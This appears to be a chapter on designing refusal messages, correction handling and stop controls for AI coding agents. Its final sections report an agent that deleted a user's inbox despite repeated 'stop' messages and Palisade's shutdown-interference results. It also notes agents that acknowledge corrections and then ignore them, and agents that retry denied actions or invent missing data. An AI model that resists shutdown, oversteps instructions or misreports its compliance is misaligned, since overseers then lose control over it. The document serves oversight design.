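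The first of these fixes needs care in a permission gate, because changing which branches a command deletes, unlike correcting a field name, changes what the agent asked for.

### A refusal message for the branch deletion

In the branch example, the user wants the server left alone but would accept the deletion of old, merged branches on their own machine. The harness could return this as the result of the denied call:

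```
DENIED. The command did not run. No branch has changed.

Reason:      These branches are on the shared server, and the user's
             request does not clearly cover the server.
Applies to:  Deleting or renaming any branch on the server.
             Retrying or splitting the command will not help.
Do next:     Use Bash to list the local branches already merged into
             main. Delete the old ones, but keep main itself.
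             This does not need approval.
At the end:  List the server branches you left in place, and ask
             the user whether any of them should go.
```

The first line is a plain refusal because the soft warning in the search experiment had so little effect. It also states what happened on the server, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether part of the command ran. The reason given leaves out how the gate detects a violation.

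"Applies to" indicates that the refusal is final and covers more than this one command. Woo and colleagues found that some models retried when they should have stopped, and stopped when they should have retried. If the refusal is temporary, the message should say so. For example, if the automated reviewer is offline, the message could read: "The reviewer is unavailable. The command did not run. Wait 30 seconds, then send it once more." Retrying is safe after a denial because the call never ran, but after a timeout the first call may have gone through, and a retry could repeat its effects.

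The directive names a tool and a specific action, which the guidance in *AgentFaultBench* didn't do for the unfinished steps. It is only a guess that this omission made the agents give up, but naming the tool adds just a few words. The request to report back comes after the permitted work and covers only the server branches. A general instruction such as "if anything is blocked, report incomplete" might lead the agent to skip the local branches too.

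The message's writer should check that the permission gate allows the action it suggests. If the message suggests a deletion but another rule denies every deletion, the agent will follow the suggestion and be refused again. Something similar happened to the models that received instructions from the database server to remove a field it required.

For placement, the harness can repeat the "Do next" and "At the end" lines in a new message after the tool result, labelled as coming from the permission gate. The system prompt can also contain a standing instruction for models that give little weight to tool results:

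```
When the permission gate denies a call, follow its "Do next" line.
Do not try to get the denied result in another way.
```

Nobody has tested this combination, and the best version probably depends on the model. A team can compare it with a bare denial on its own agent, but smaller effects take more runs to detect. A difference as large as Haiku's on NQ, from 25.3% after a bare token to 69.6% after a directive, would usually show up in fewer than 20 runs of each message. Confirming a gain of two percentage points in completed tasks, like the one LEANGUARD recorded with feedback, would take about 8,000 runs of each.

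## Corrections in the user's own words

A person who rejects an agent's action usually types only a few words, whereas a harness can send the same carefully written refusal every time. The person's comment joins the conversation as ordinary text, which the model reads before choosing its next step. It doesn't change any permission rule and may not last beyond the session.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents about how they monitor and correct the agents. The same preferences and fixes came up in task after task, but the users rarely saved them, so they kept repeating similar corrections.

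### What each kind of "no" tells the agent

If the user rejects the deletion of three branches on the shared server, they might type "no", "no, delete the merged local ones", or "no, because my colleagues use that server". From each reply, the agent can work out different things about cases that haven't come up yet.

| Comment | What the agent learns | Read too broadly | Read too narrowly |
|---|---|---|---|
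| "No" | This command is unwelcome now | Never delete any branch | Delete the same branches one at a time |
| "No, delete the merged local ones" | What to do next | Delete merged local branches in every project, unasked | Delete old release files from the server next week |
| "No, because my colleagues use that server" | What the user wants to protect | Stop uploading finished work to the server | Rename the server branches instead |

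The agent knows what to do next from the instruction, but it can follow the instruction without knowing what was wrong with the first attempt. The reason applies to many more later cases, but the agent has to judge which actions would bother the colleagues. For example, uploading finished work also changes a server they use, but they would presumably welcome it.

A comment can also depend on circumstances that the user never mentions. "Don't commit that" may only mean "not until I've looked at it". Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) ran into this problem in *SWE-WhatIf* when they tried to simulate real users so that developers could rerun a recorded session with a different agent. Resending the old messages doesn't work, because a complaint about committing too early makes no sense if the new agent waited. Their simulated user therefore keeps a list of what the person wanted and under what conditions.

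Kim and colleagues reran 89 sessions with two agents, one told to avoid whatever the original user had objected to and the other told to repeat it. They scored each agent on finished work and the number of messages the user had to send. With their simulated user, the agent that avoided those actions did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23. With a simulated user limited to the person's recorded messages, the difference could easily be chance. When an agent took a new path, often none of the recorded messages fitted, so this second simulated user mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. The test compares simulators, but an agent that stores corrections word for word has the same problem.

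### The mushroom guide

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the choice between an instruction, which names an action ("do X"), and a description of what makes actions good or bad ("because Y"). Which is better depends on how long the listener will have to act alone.

In their scenario, a guide who knows the value of every mushroom makes one remark to a tourist who knows nothing. Suppose green adds 2 points and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and being red or plain changes nothing. That gives nine kinds of mushroom, and the tourist picks one from each patch of three. If the guide names a mushroom, the tourist takes it from any patch that has it and picks at random in the others. If the guide gives the value of a feature, the tourist uses it to estimate each mushroom's value and usually picks the one that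 looks best.

Let H be the number of patches the tourist will visit, counting the present one. Sumers and colleagues call this the horizon. The average value of a remark is

```
value  =  (1/H) × reward in this patch
          + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a later patch
```

The table applies this formula to a patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a plain blue one (−2). It uses the paper's setting for how reliably the tourist picks the best-looking mushroom.

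| The guide's remark | This patch | A later patch | Average, 1 patch | Average, 2 patches | Average, 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | **0.67** | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | **0.79** |

The instruction works perfectly in this patch but poorly in later ones, because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom and the tourist takes it even when a better green one grows beside it. The remark about green is useless in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it helps later because about three quarters of patches have at least one.

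Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated all 84 possible patches. Instructions did best when the tourist had one choice to make, and descriptions overtook them as the tourist had more choices to make. With only three mushrooms to choose from, a good description was nearly as useful as an instruction even in the first patch, but instructions have a bigger advantage when there are more options.

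"Delete the merged local ones" is enough if the agent has one repository to tidy while the user watches, but the user should also mention the colleagues if the agent will tidy five more overnight.

### What people chose to say

Sumers and colleagues tested whether people talk this way by recruiting 119 people online to play the guide, and kept the 99 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Each participant advised 28 tourists by choosing an instruction or a description from a menu. The guide could see only one patch on each tourist's itinerary, which could include up to three more.

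Participants favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the rest, and 96 of the 99 used both. They departed from the model in one respect, by regularly telling the truth. A guide who cared only about the tourist's score would exaggerate, because claiming that spots are worth +2 makes the tourist choose them more reliably. A programmer who has just lost an afternoon's work may be more likely to exaggerate, for example by typing "never touch the server again".

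A listener can also learn from the guide's choice of remark. Sumers and colleagues built a second listener that considers every combination of feature values and horizons, and asks how likely a helpful guide would be to make this remark in each case:

```
P(values | remark, patch)
    ∝  Σ over H of  P(remark | values, patch, H) × P(H) × P(values)
```

This listener generalises cautiously from an instruction, which suggests that the guide was thinking only about the present patch, and more widely from a description, which suggests a longer horizon. With the participants' actual remarks, it would earn an average of 0.94 points in a later patch, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took the remarks literally, and 0.83 and 0.91 for two that assumed a fixed horizon. Guessing wrongly about how widely a remark applies therefore loses some of the benefit.

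The participants had an easier task than someone answering an approval prompt. They knew the value of every feature, the menu kept their remarks precise, and the simulated tourist always knew what "green" meant. A user's reason is often vaguer, and an agent may not know which servers the user's colleagues use. The model also allowed only one remark, so it couldn't be used to test an instruction combined with a reason, such as "Delete only the merged local branches, because my colleagues use the server." That comment gives the agent a safe next step even if the agent misunderstands the reason.

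### Criticism, advice and daily practice

Samantha Krening and Karen Feigh compared yes-or-no criticism with advice before there were language-model agents, in an experiment published in 2018. It used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. People trained one agent by criticising its actions and another by advising it what to do. Both agents used the same learning algorithm, though the participants didn't know this. They found the agent that took advice less frustrating and thought it performed better and was more intelligent. Krening and Feigh list empowerment and the agent's compliance among the factors that shaped the participants' experience.

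Sumers and colleagues cite other research in which people used rewards and punishments to communicate, rather than just to reinforce behavior. A user who types "no" for the third time probably has something specific in mind, but the agent can't tell what it is from that word alone.

The closest comparison for language-model agents is LEANGUARD's test of denials with and without feedback, which measured the agents but not their users' frustration.

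Users often correct their agents. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected coding sessions from developers who work on public projects and had installed a tool that records their sessions. They first released the data in April 2026, and the September version held almost 18,000 sessions. In that version, users of Claude Code pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response.

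Pushback here covers corrections, rejections and failure reports. In the paper's examples, one user corrects the agent for overlooking an available data field, another undoes the agent's work and asks for a completely different approach, and a third sends a screenshot of a feature that is still broken after the agent reported fixing it. The 45.7% figure combines all three kinds, so it doesn't measure how often people give a bare "no".

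The figure is also rough, because a small language model labelled the messages. On 100 messages that people had labelled, it was right 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time about the type. If all its mistakes ran in one direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The definition of a correction also includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", which don't mean the agent did anything wrong.

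The developers were early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of sessions came from the tool's maker. Sessions in which the user threw away all the agent's work may be missing, and these probably contained many complaints.

Most of this pushback came after the agent had finished its turn, when changing course is harder than at an approval prompt. Agents rarely ask for advice earlier. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

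### Following a correction now and later

Agents usually respond to a written correction in the short term. The best evidence comes from Meta, where *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that monitors coding agents. If an agent ignores an instruction, edits something it shouldn't, repeats itself or keeps misusing a tool, the program adds a plain-text list of dos and don'ts to the conversation, hidden from the user.

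In 5,194 runs with one such correction, the agent recovered 90.9% of the time, meaning that the particular misbehaviour stopped and the agent made clear progress over the next 15 steps. The rate was 87.8% when the agent had strayed from what the user asked.

That 90.9% overstates how well the corrections worked, because a run in which the first correction failed was more likely to receive a second and so no longer count among the runs with only one. In runs with several corrections, the rate was about 80%. A model also judged which runs had recovered, and when Nanda and colleagues checked some by hand, about one in seven of the runs it had counted as recovered had not recovered. Some agents would also have recovered without a correction. The stronger result is from a 15-day trial in which the program was switched on for half the traffic. Those sessions had fewer failed tool calls and needed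 fewer interventions from engineers.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested whether corrections from past sessions still affected agents' behaviour in new tasks. In about two months of one developer's work with coding agents, they found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to check, such as cleaning up temporary files. The task prompts didn't mention the preferences. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

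| What the agent had from earlier sessions | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Past corrections found by a memory system | 42.5% |
| All the preferences, written as rules | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Giving an agent the rule wasn't enough to make the agent follow it. Removing irrelevant rules didn't help, so the agents weren't simply overlooking the right rule in a long list. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the correction, or even repeated it in its plan, but didn't carry it out. In others, it treated the preference as less important than finishing the task.

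The improvement from checks is about five of the 29 preferences per model, all from one developer's history. Zhou and colleagues also chose preferences that had repeatedly caused trouble, which probably made the test harder than ordinary use. Still, the gap between knowing a preference and acting on it is large, and a user who sees the agent reply "Understood" has little reason to expect that gap.

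### From a comment to a standing rule

A user who is tired of repeating a correction can turn it into a standing rule. The rule saves effort whenever it fits a later case and creates work when it doesn't. Suppose typing the correction takes 15 seconds, setting up a rule takes 30, and each case the rule gets wrong takes two minutes to notice and repair. Over the next 20 cases, the user's time comes out like this:

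| Cases the rule gets wrong | Typing saved | Repairs and set-up | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 285 seconds | 150 seconds | 135 seconds saved |
| 2 of 20 | 270 seconds | 270 seconds | No difference |
| 3 of 20 | 255 seconds | 390 seconds | 135 seconds lost |

These numbers are invented, but they show how little room for error there is. If the rule allows actions and mistakenly lets the agent delete a colleague's work, the repair will take far longer than two minutes, so an allow rule needs a much better fit than a deny rule.

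Janus is an experimental permission assistant by Natalie Brigham and three colleagues. Ting Yan writes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that it can turn one decision into a broader rule that may not fit a later case. For example, a user might let an agent delete the branch typo-fix from the server because its work is already in main. The rule "allow branch deletions" would leave out that reason, so it would also let the agent delete release-2.3, which has six commits that exist nowhere else.

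Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems keep a boundary in place when the agent changes its plan, which requires the system to have information about what the boundary was protecting.

Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, which uses a model to interpret each correction before saving anything. The system tries to determine whether the correction should outlast the current task, where it applies and what the exceptions are. In the paper's example, the user tells the agent to keep the reasons for workarounds "in this project", so the rule covers only that project. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, the rule stays inactive. TellOnce compares new feedback with existing rules and removes an old requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. The user's current instructions always take priority over the learned rules.

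TellOnce then prepares a check where it can. A short program can check a simple requirement with no exceptions, and a language model judges the others. Before using a check, the system makes up examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a separate model labels them without seeing the intended answers. TellOnce uses the check only if the labels match the intended answers and the check gives the right result on every example. The check can then block a proposed action or send finished work back for revision.

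Zhou and colleagues tested the whole process with three simulated users, who gave corrections during a set of learning tasks and then said nothing more. The table shows how often the agent broke at least one preference in later rounds of ClawArena, a collection of agent tasks.

| Model | No memory of corrections | Relevant rules as text | Rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
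| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |

The agents with no memory had never received the preferences, so their scores don't reflect disobedience. Written rules helped the two GPT models a lot and Haiku much less. Checks lowered the rate by about 16 more points for each model and hardly changed how well the agents did the tasks. On a set of travel-planning tasks, written rules already worked well and checks added at most 2.7 points. Results varied considerably between the simulated users, and the experiment didn't examine users who keep changing their minds.

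Even with checks, the best of these agents broke a preference in more than a third of ClawArena rounds. A user who needs a guarantee about a particular action should still write a deny rule.

TRACE, an earlier system, is closer to ordinary permission rules. According to *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), it turns corrections into rules about which files to leave alone, which commands to run and when to ask for confirmation, and enforces them by checking each command against a text pattern before it runs. Each rule must state when it applies and when it doesn't. Text patterns can't check a correction about what the finished program should do, such as whether it counts from zero or one. Because each rule comes from a correction, it exists only after something has gone wrong.

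Yan, Lei and colleagues instead turn corrections into skills, packages of written guidance that an agent can load for suitable tasks. Their system, VibeTrace, also lets the user return to the step where a run went wrong, add a correction and continue from there, keeping the earlier good work. In a test on standard programming problems, skills reduced the cost by 15.5% and raised the share of problems solved from 65% to 68%. The saving is useful, but the three-point gain could be chance.

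The user needs a way to find and change the rule, whatever form it takes. Michael and Roesner found that most of the commercial agents they examined let users control permissions they had already granted, but few of the research systems let users edit or withdraw them. Being able to find and change a rule matters more when the agent has learned it, since the user may not remember the passing remark that produced it.

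Ting Yan suggests having the system propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. If someone keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. It could also permit a one-time exception, so the user doesn't have to rewrite the rule for an unusual case. In the branch example, after a second similar correction, the harness could ask, "Block branch deletions on the shared server, in this project only?" Even people who prefer "ask" to a broad rule might accept a narrow one based on a correction they have just made twice, though nobody has tested this.

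## Stopping an agent that is already working

A user who sees an agent doing something wrong can stop it in four ways: type a message that the model reads at its next step, interrupt the current turn, end the agent's process (the running program), or revoke the credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, it uses to access other services. Only the typed message depends on the model's cooperation.

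### Four ways to stop

| Way to stop | Who carries it out | When it takes effect | What the agent learns | What may be left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed message | The model | After the running tool calls finish | Whatever the user wrote | Everything those calls did, plus whatever the model does next |
| Interrupt | The harness | At once, for the current turn | Nothing more until the user writes again | A half-finished step and background commands |
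| Ending the process | The operating system | At once | Nothing, unless someone resumes the session | A half-finished step, detached programs and requests already sent |
| Revoking credentials | The other service | Usually at the next request | An access error | The agent itself, still running |

**A typed message** may take minutes to reach the model, because Claude Code holds it until the running tool calls finish. A shell command has two minutes to run by default, and the model can request up to ten. When the time runs out, Claude Code moves most commands to the background, where they continue. The command may therefore still be running when the model reads a typed "stop".

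Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes a shortcut, Ctrl+Enter, that sends queued messages without waiting. If a shell command is running, the shortcut moves it to the background instead of cancelling it. If a user types "stop deleting" and presses Ctrl+Enter, the model gets the message sooner, but the deletion script keeps running unless the model or the user stops it.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control from a chat app, has a similar default. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the harness delivers a new message after the current tool calls and before the model's next step. Two other settings hold messages until the run has ended, so an ordinary request to stop arrives too late.

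**An interrupt** stops the agent without waiting for the model. After the user presses Escape in Claude Code, the harness keeps the work done so far and sends any messages the user had queued, so an old queued request can restart the agent.

Interrupting a turn may not stop everything the turn started. A background command started by Claude Code's main conversation can keep running after the turn ends, and in a local session it has no time limit. The user can find and stop it with the /tasks command. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Interactive mode* lists a separate shortcut for stopping background subagents, which are agents that the main agent has given part of the job. If a background subagent is asking for permission to make a call, pressing Escape denies only that call and the subagent continues.

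OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide for developers who build Codex into their own apps, describes one request that adds a message to a running turn and another that interrupts the turn. The effect of a stop button therefore depends on which request the developer connected to it. A third request, still experimental, stops background terminals, which suggests that an interrupt alone may leave them running.

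**Ending the process** is more thorough. When the user exits Claude Code, the harness also stops its background tasks, but those tasks continue if the user moves the session to the background instead. According to OpenClaw's *Background process*, a program on a Mac that has detached itself from the command that started it keeps running even after OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, stops.

Ending an agent's process leaves the saved conversation with no explanation of why the work stopped. If the user later resumes that conversation, the original request is still there, so the agent may start the work again.

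**Revoking credentials** works even when the user can't reach the computer or doesn't know which programs are still running. But some services keep accepting an access token until it expires, even after the user has withdrawn permission, and other programs that share the credential will fail too. The agent also receives only an error. In the test by Woo and colleagues, some agents that received an ordinary access error kept retrying or invented the missing data.

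None of the four ways to stop an agent undoes what it has already done. If the agent has already sent the command to delete the three branches, the server may still delete them after the user presses Escape, ends the process or revokes the agent's access.

### The inbox and the Mac mini

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. She asked it to look through an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots.

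The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the conversation, and she says her instruction was lost in the process. The agent then started deleting her mail.

Yue's screenshots show four messages in about three minutes. At 6:00 she asked the agent what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. She ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host". Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* gives the same account.

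The written instruction and the typed messages failed, but ending the processes worked. She might have been able to stop the agent from the phone by withdrawing its access to her email, but none of these accounts mentions her trying that.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes the agent as not stopping when told to. The cause may be the harness rather than disobedience. The harness aborts a run only if the user's whole message matches an entry on a list of stop phrases, and it passes any other message to the model as ordinary text. PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini* (2026) reports a reply to Yue which claimed that the single word "stop" would have worked. She had used "stop" only as part of longer messages.

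According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), the next day's test version added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. Yue doesn't appear in the notes, but all three of her orders are now on the list in OpenClaw's *FAQ*. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the model read her messages and carried on or the messages were still waiting in a queue, so the incident is better evidence of a badly designed stop channel than of a model that refuses to stop.

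The story also comes only from Yue's own posts, which the news reports repeat. PC Gamer's writer found it strange that she hadn't tried "stop" by itself and suggested the story might not be real, but acknowledged that people panic. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake".

Even with the longer list, a user who adds a reason turns an enforced stop into a request. "Stop, that's my real inbox" doesn't match any phrase on the list, so by default it waits for the current tool calls to finish, and whether the agent then stops depends on the model. The whole message has to match so that "ask the builders to stop by on Friday" doesn't end the run.

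To stop background processes, OpenClaw advises the user to ask the agent to run a kill command. This is fine for routine cleanup, but in an emergency it relies on the agent the user is trying to stop.

Yue's agent later apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again. Zhou and colleagues found that agents often acknowledge a correction and then fail to apply it, so a user in her position should also remove the agent's permission to delete mail.

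### How often people interrupt

Interruptions are an ordinary part of working with agents. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code users interrupted the agent at a rate of 4.5%. The rate was similar whether the agent had written all the code or none of it, and it stayed steady over time.

Most turns leave users little time to step in. The median lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten ended within a minute and a half. By the time a user notices a mistake, the turn is usually over, so being able to undo the work matters more than being able to stop it. But one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. Stopping a turn that long could prevent much more damage, though the user is also much less likely to be watching.

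The harness carries out an interrupt regardless of the model's behavior, so these figures don't measure obedience. They also provide little evidence about whether the interruptions were good decisions. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that many had ended with an interruption before the agent produced anything useful. Some of those users may have been right to stop the agent, but their sessions would still be rated as failures.

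### Do models stop when told?

Whether a typed message works depends on the model. In Meta's monitoring program, agents usually dropped the misbehaviour after one written correction, which is fairly encouraging. A change of plan can be harder for a model to handle. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues changed a problem while the model was still reasoning about it. Performance fell by up to 60% when the update came late, and some models seemed to doubt the new information. When the researchers instead demanded an early answer, some models abandoned their reasoning and answered incorrectly.

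Those models were solving mathematics and programming problems, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would leave a server alone after a late message. It suggests that failing to understand the message and being unwilling to follow it can be separate problems.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, looked at willingness more directly. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that its computer would shut down, which would leave the remaining problems unsolved. The researchers recorded whether the model interfered with the shutdown.

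In Palisade's early tests, OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt didn't mention allowing it. Adding one sentence that told o3 to allow itself to be shut down reduced this to 7 of 100. That is still too many failures for a reliable stop control, and with only 100 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

The later paper covered more models and found rates as high as 97% in some conditions. Compliance depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt stated the instruction, and on how far it suggested that the model's own survival was at stake. Models were also less likely to comply when the instruction was in the system prompt than in the user's message, which is surprising because developers normally use the system prompt for their most important instructions.

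Critics objected that the prompt instructed the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible, without specifying which took priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini stopped interfering. The researchers concluded that the models had been confused about what the user wanted rather than trying to survive.

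This explains the o3 result well but is less convincing for the whole set of models, because Schlatter and colleagues found that some still interfered after explicit instructions not to. The setting was also artificial. The problems were trivial, nobody had anything to lose whether the shutdown succeeded or failed, and a model may treat an odd obstacle in a test as part of the puzzle. The rates therefore don't show how often agents resist being stopped during real work, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

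The dispute about agents' motives matters less when designing a stop button, because an agent that keeps deleting because it thinks the user wants the job finished does the same damage as one that wants to keep running. An easy remedy is to add a standing instruction such as "Stopping when told takes priority over finishing the task," but the reliable remedy is to put the stop in the harness or another system that the agent can't change.

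### Why a learning agent might avoid interruption

If interruptions reduce the rewards an agent learns from, it may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it, even without a wish to survive. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Unlike the off-switch game discussed earlier, in which a machine reasons about its user's wishes, their analysis concerns what a machine learns from experience.

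In the paper's example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it often rains, and then a person has to stop the robot and bring it inside. As a result, the robot may learn an unintended preference for sorting.

Whether it does depends on the learning rule. Let Q(s, a) be the robot's estimate of the total reward that follows from action a in situation s. After each action the robot receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and adjusts the estimate. Two standard rules are:

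```
Q-learning:  Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

over all a′

Sarsa:       Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]
                                    a′ = the action that really came next
```

Here α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The rules differ only in a′. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, even if the robot didn't get to take it. Sarsa uses the action that followed, including one that a person forced on the robot.

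Suppose sorting is worth 6, carrying is worth 10, and being brought back inside is worth 0. A person interrupts half of the trips, and later rewards count in full (γ = 1).

| Learning rule | Estimated value of going outside | Value of sorting | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | max(10, 0) = 10 | 6 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 6 | Stay inside |

Q-learning ignores the interruptions because its estimates are based on what the robot could have done if nobody had stepped in, which is carry boxes. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense. They also proved that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update using the action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the forced one. Sarsa's estimate for going outside then rises to 10.

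The proof covers only what the agent learns in the long run, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action often enough to learn its value. People can interrupt the robot more and more often, but not so often from the start that it never learns what carrying is worth. The proof also assumes that an interruption only changes the agent's behaviour temporarily. If the interruption reduces the reward in some other way, for example because a person records the run as a failure, the agent can still learn to avoid being interrupted.

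That last point matters for language-model agents. Developers usually train them by rewarding whole runs, a method that neither rule in the table describes. If an interrupted run scores zero because the task is unfinished, training favours behaviour that leads to fewer interruptions. Leaving interrupted runs out of the training data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a run in which the agent ignored the stop and finished the task would still be rewarded. A developer would have to penalise that run or reward agents for stopping.

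Palisade's researchers suggested a plausible but unproven explanation for their results, which is that this general kind of training can reward a model more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions.

### A bare stop or an explained one?

A bare stop message is quicker to send and harder to misunderstand than one that adds a reason and a next step. In OpenClaw, it is also the only kind of message that makes the harness abort the run by default. The longer message has to go through the model, but the agent learns from it what was wrong and how to leave things in order. I know of no experiment that compares the two on working agents.

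The user doesn't have to choose, because the two can go in sequence. Interrupt first, then explain while nothing is running. If the user had pressed Escape during the branch deletion, the next message could be:

```
I stopped you because release-2.3 is still in use.
First, check which of the three branches are still on the server.
The command may have finished before I stopped it. Change nothing there.
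Then tell me what is missing and whether this computer has a copy.
After that, you can delete merged local branches, except main.
```

The check comes first because neither the user nor the agent can be sure what the cancelled command did. Without the check, the agent may assume the deletion failed and try again, or assume it succeeded and report the wrong result. The last line lets the agent resume the permitted part of the job.

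Stopping an agent immediately is sometimes the wrong choice, because a half-finished action can do more harm than a finished one. Waiting is better when the extra damage done in the meantime is smaller than the expected damage from leaving a step half finished. Suppose an agent is 30 seconds from finishing the conversion of a customer database that the user wanted left alone. Reversing the finished conversion would take ten minutes. Stopping now has a 50% chance of leaving the tables half converted, which would take an hour to repair, so the expected repair time is 30 minutes. The user should let the step finish and type "Finish this step, then stop and wait for me."

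An agent deleting emails is the opposite case, because each deletion is complete in itself and stopping between two of them breaks nothing. At two deletions a second, waiting 30 seconds to stop loses another 60 messages. A worried user won't calculate this, so the default should be to stop at once. Developers should also build risky tools so that a cancelled operation either completes or changes nothing.

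When nobody is watching, the stop has to come from a limit set in advance. Claude Code, for example, stops a background command in an unattended session after a set time, usually 30 minutes, and Anthropic says the harness then gives the model the reason. The model can restart the command with a longer limit if it is still needed. Telling the model it can restart is fine for a slow test run but would be dangerous after a stop like Yue's. A harness should therefore tell the agent whether time ran out or a person objected, and let it restart without asking only if time ran out.
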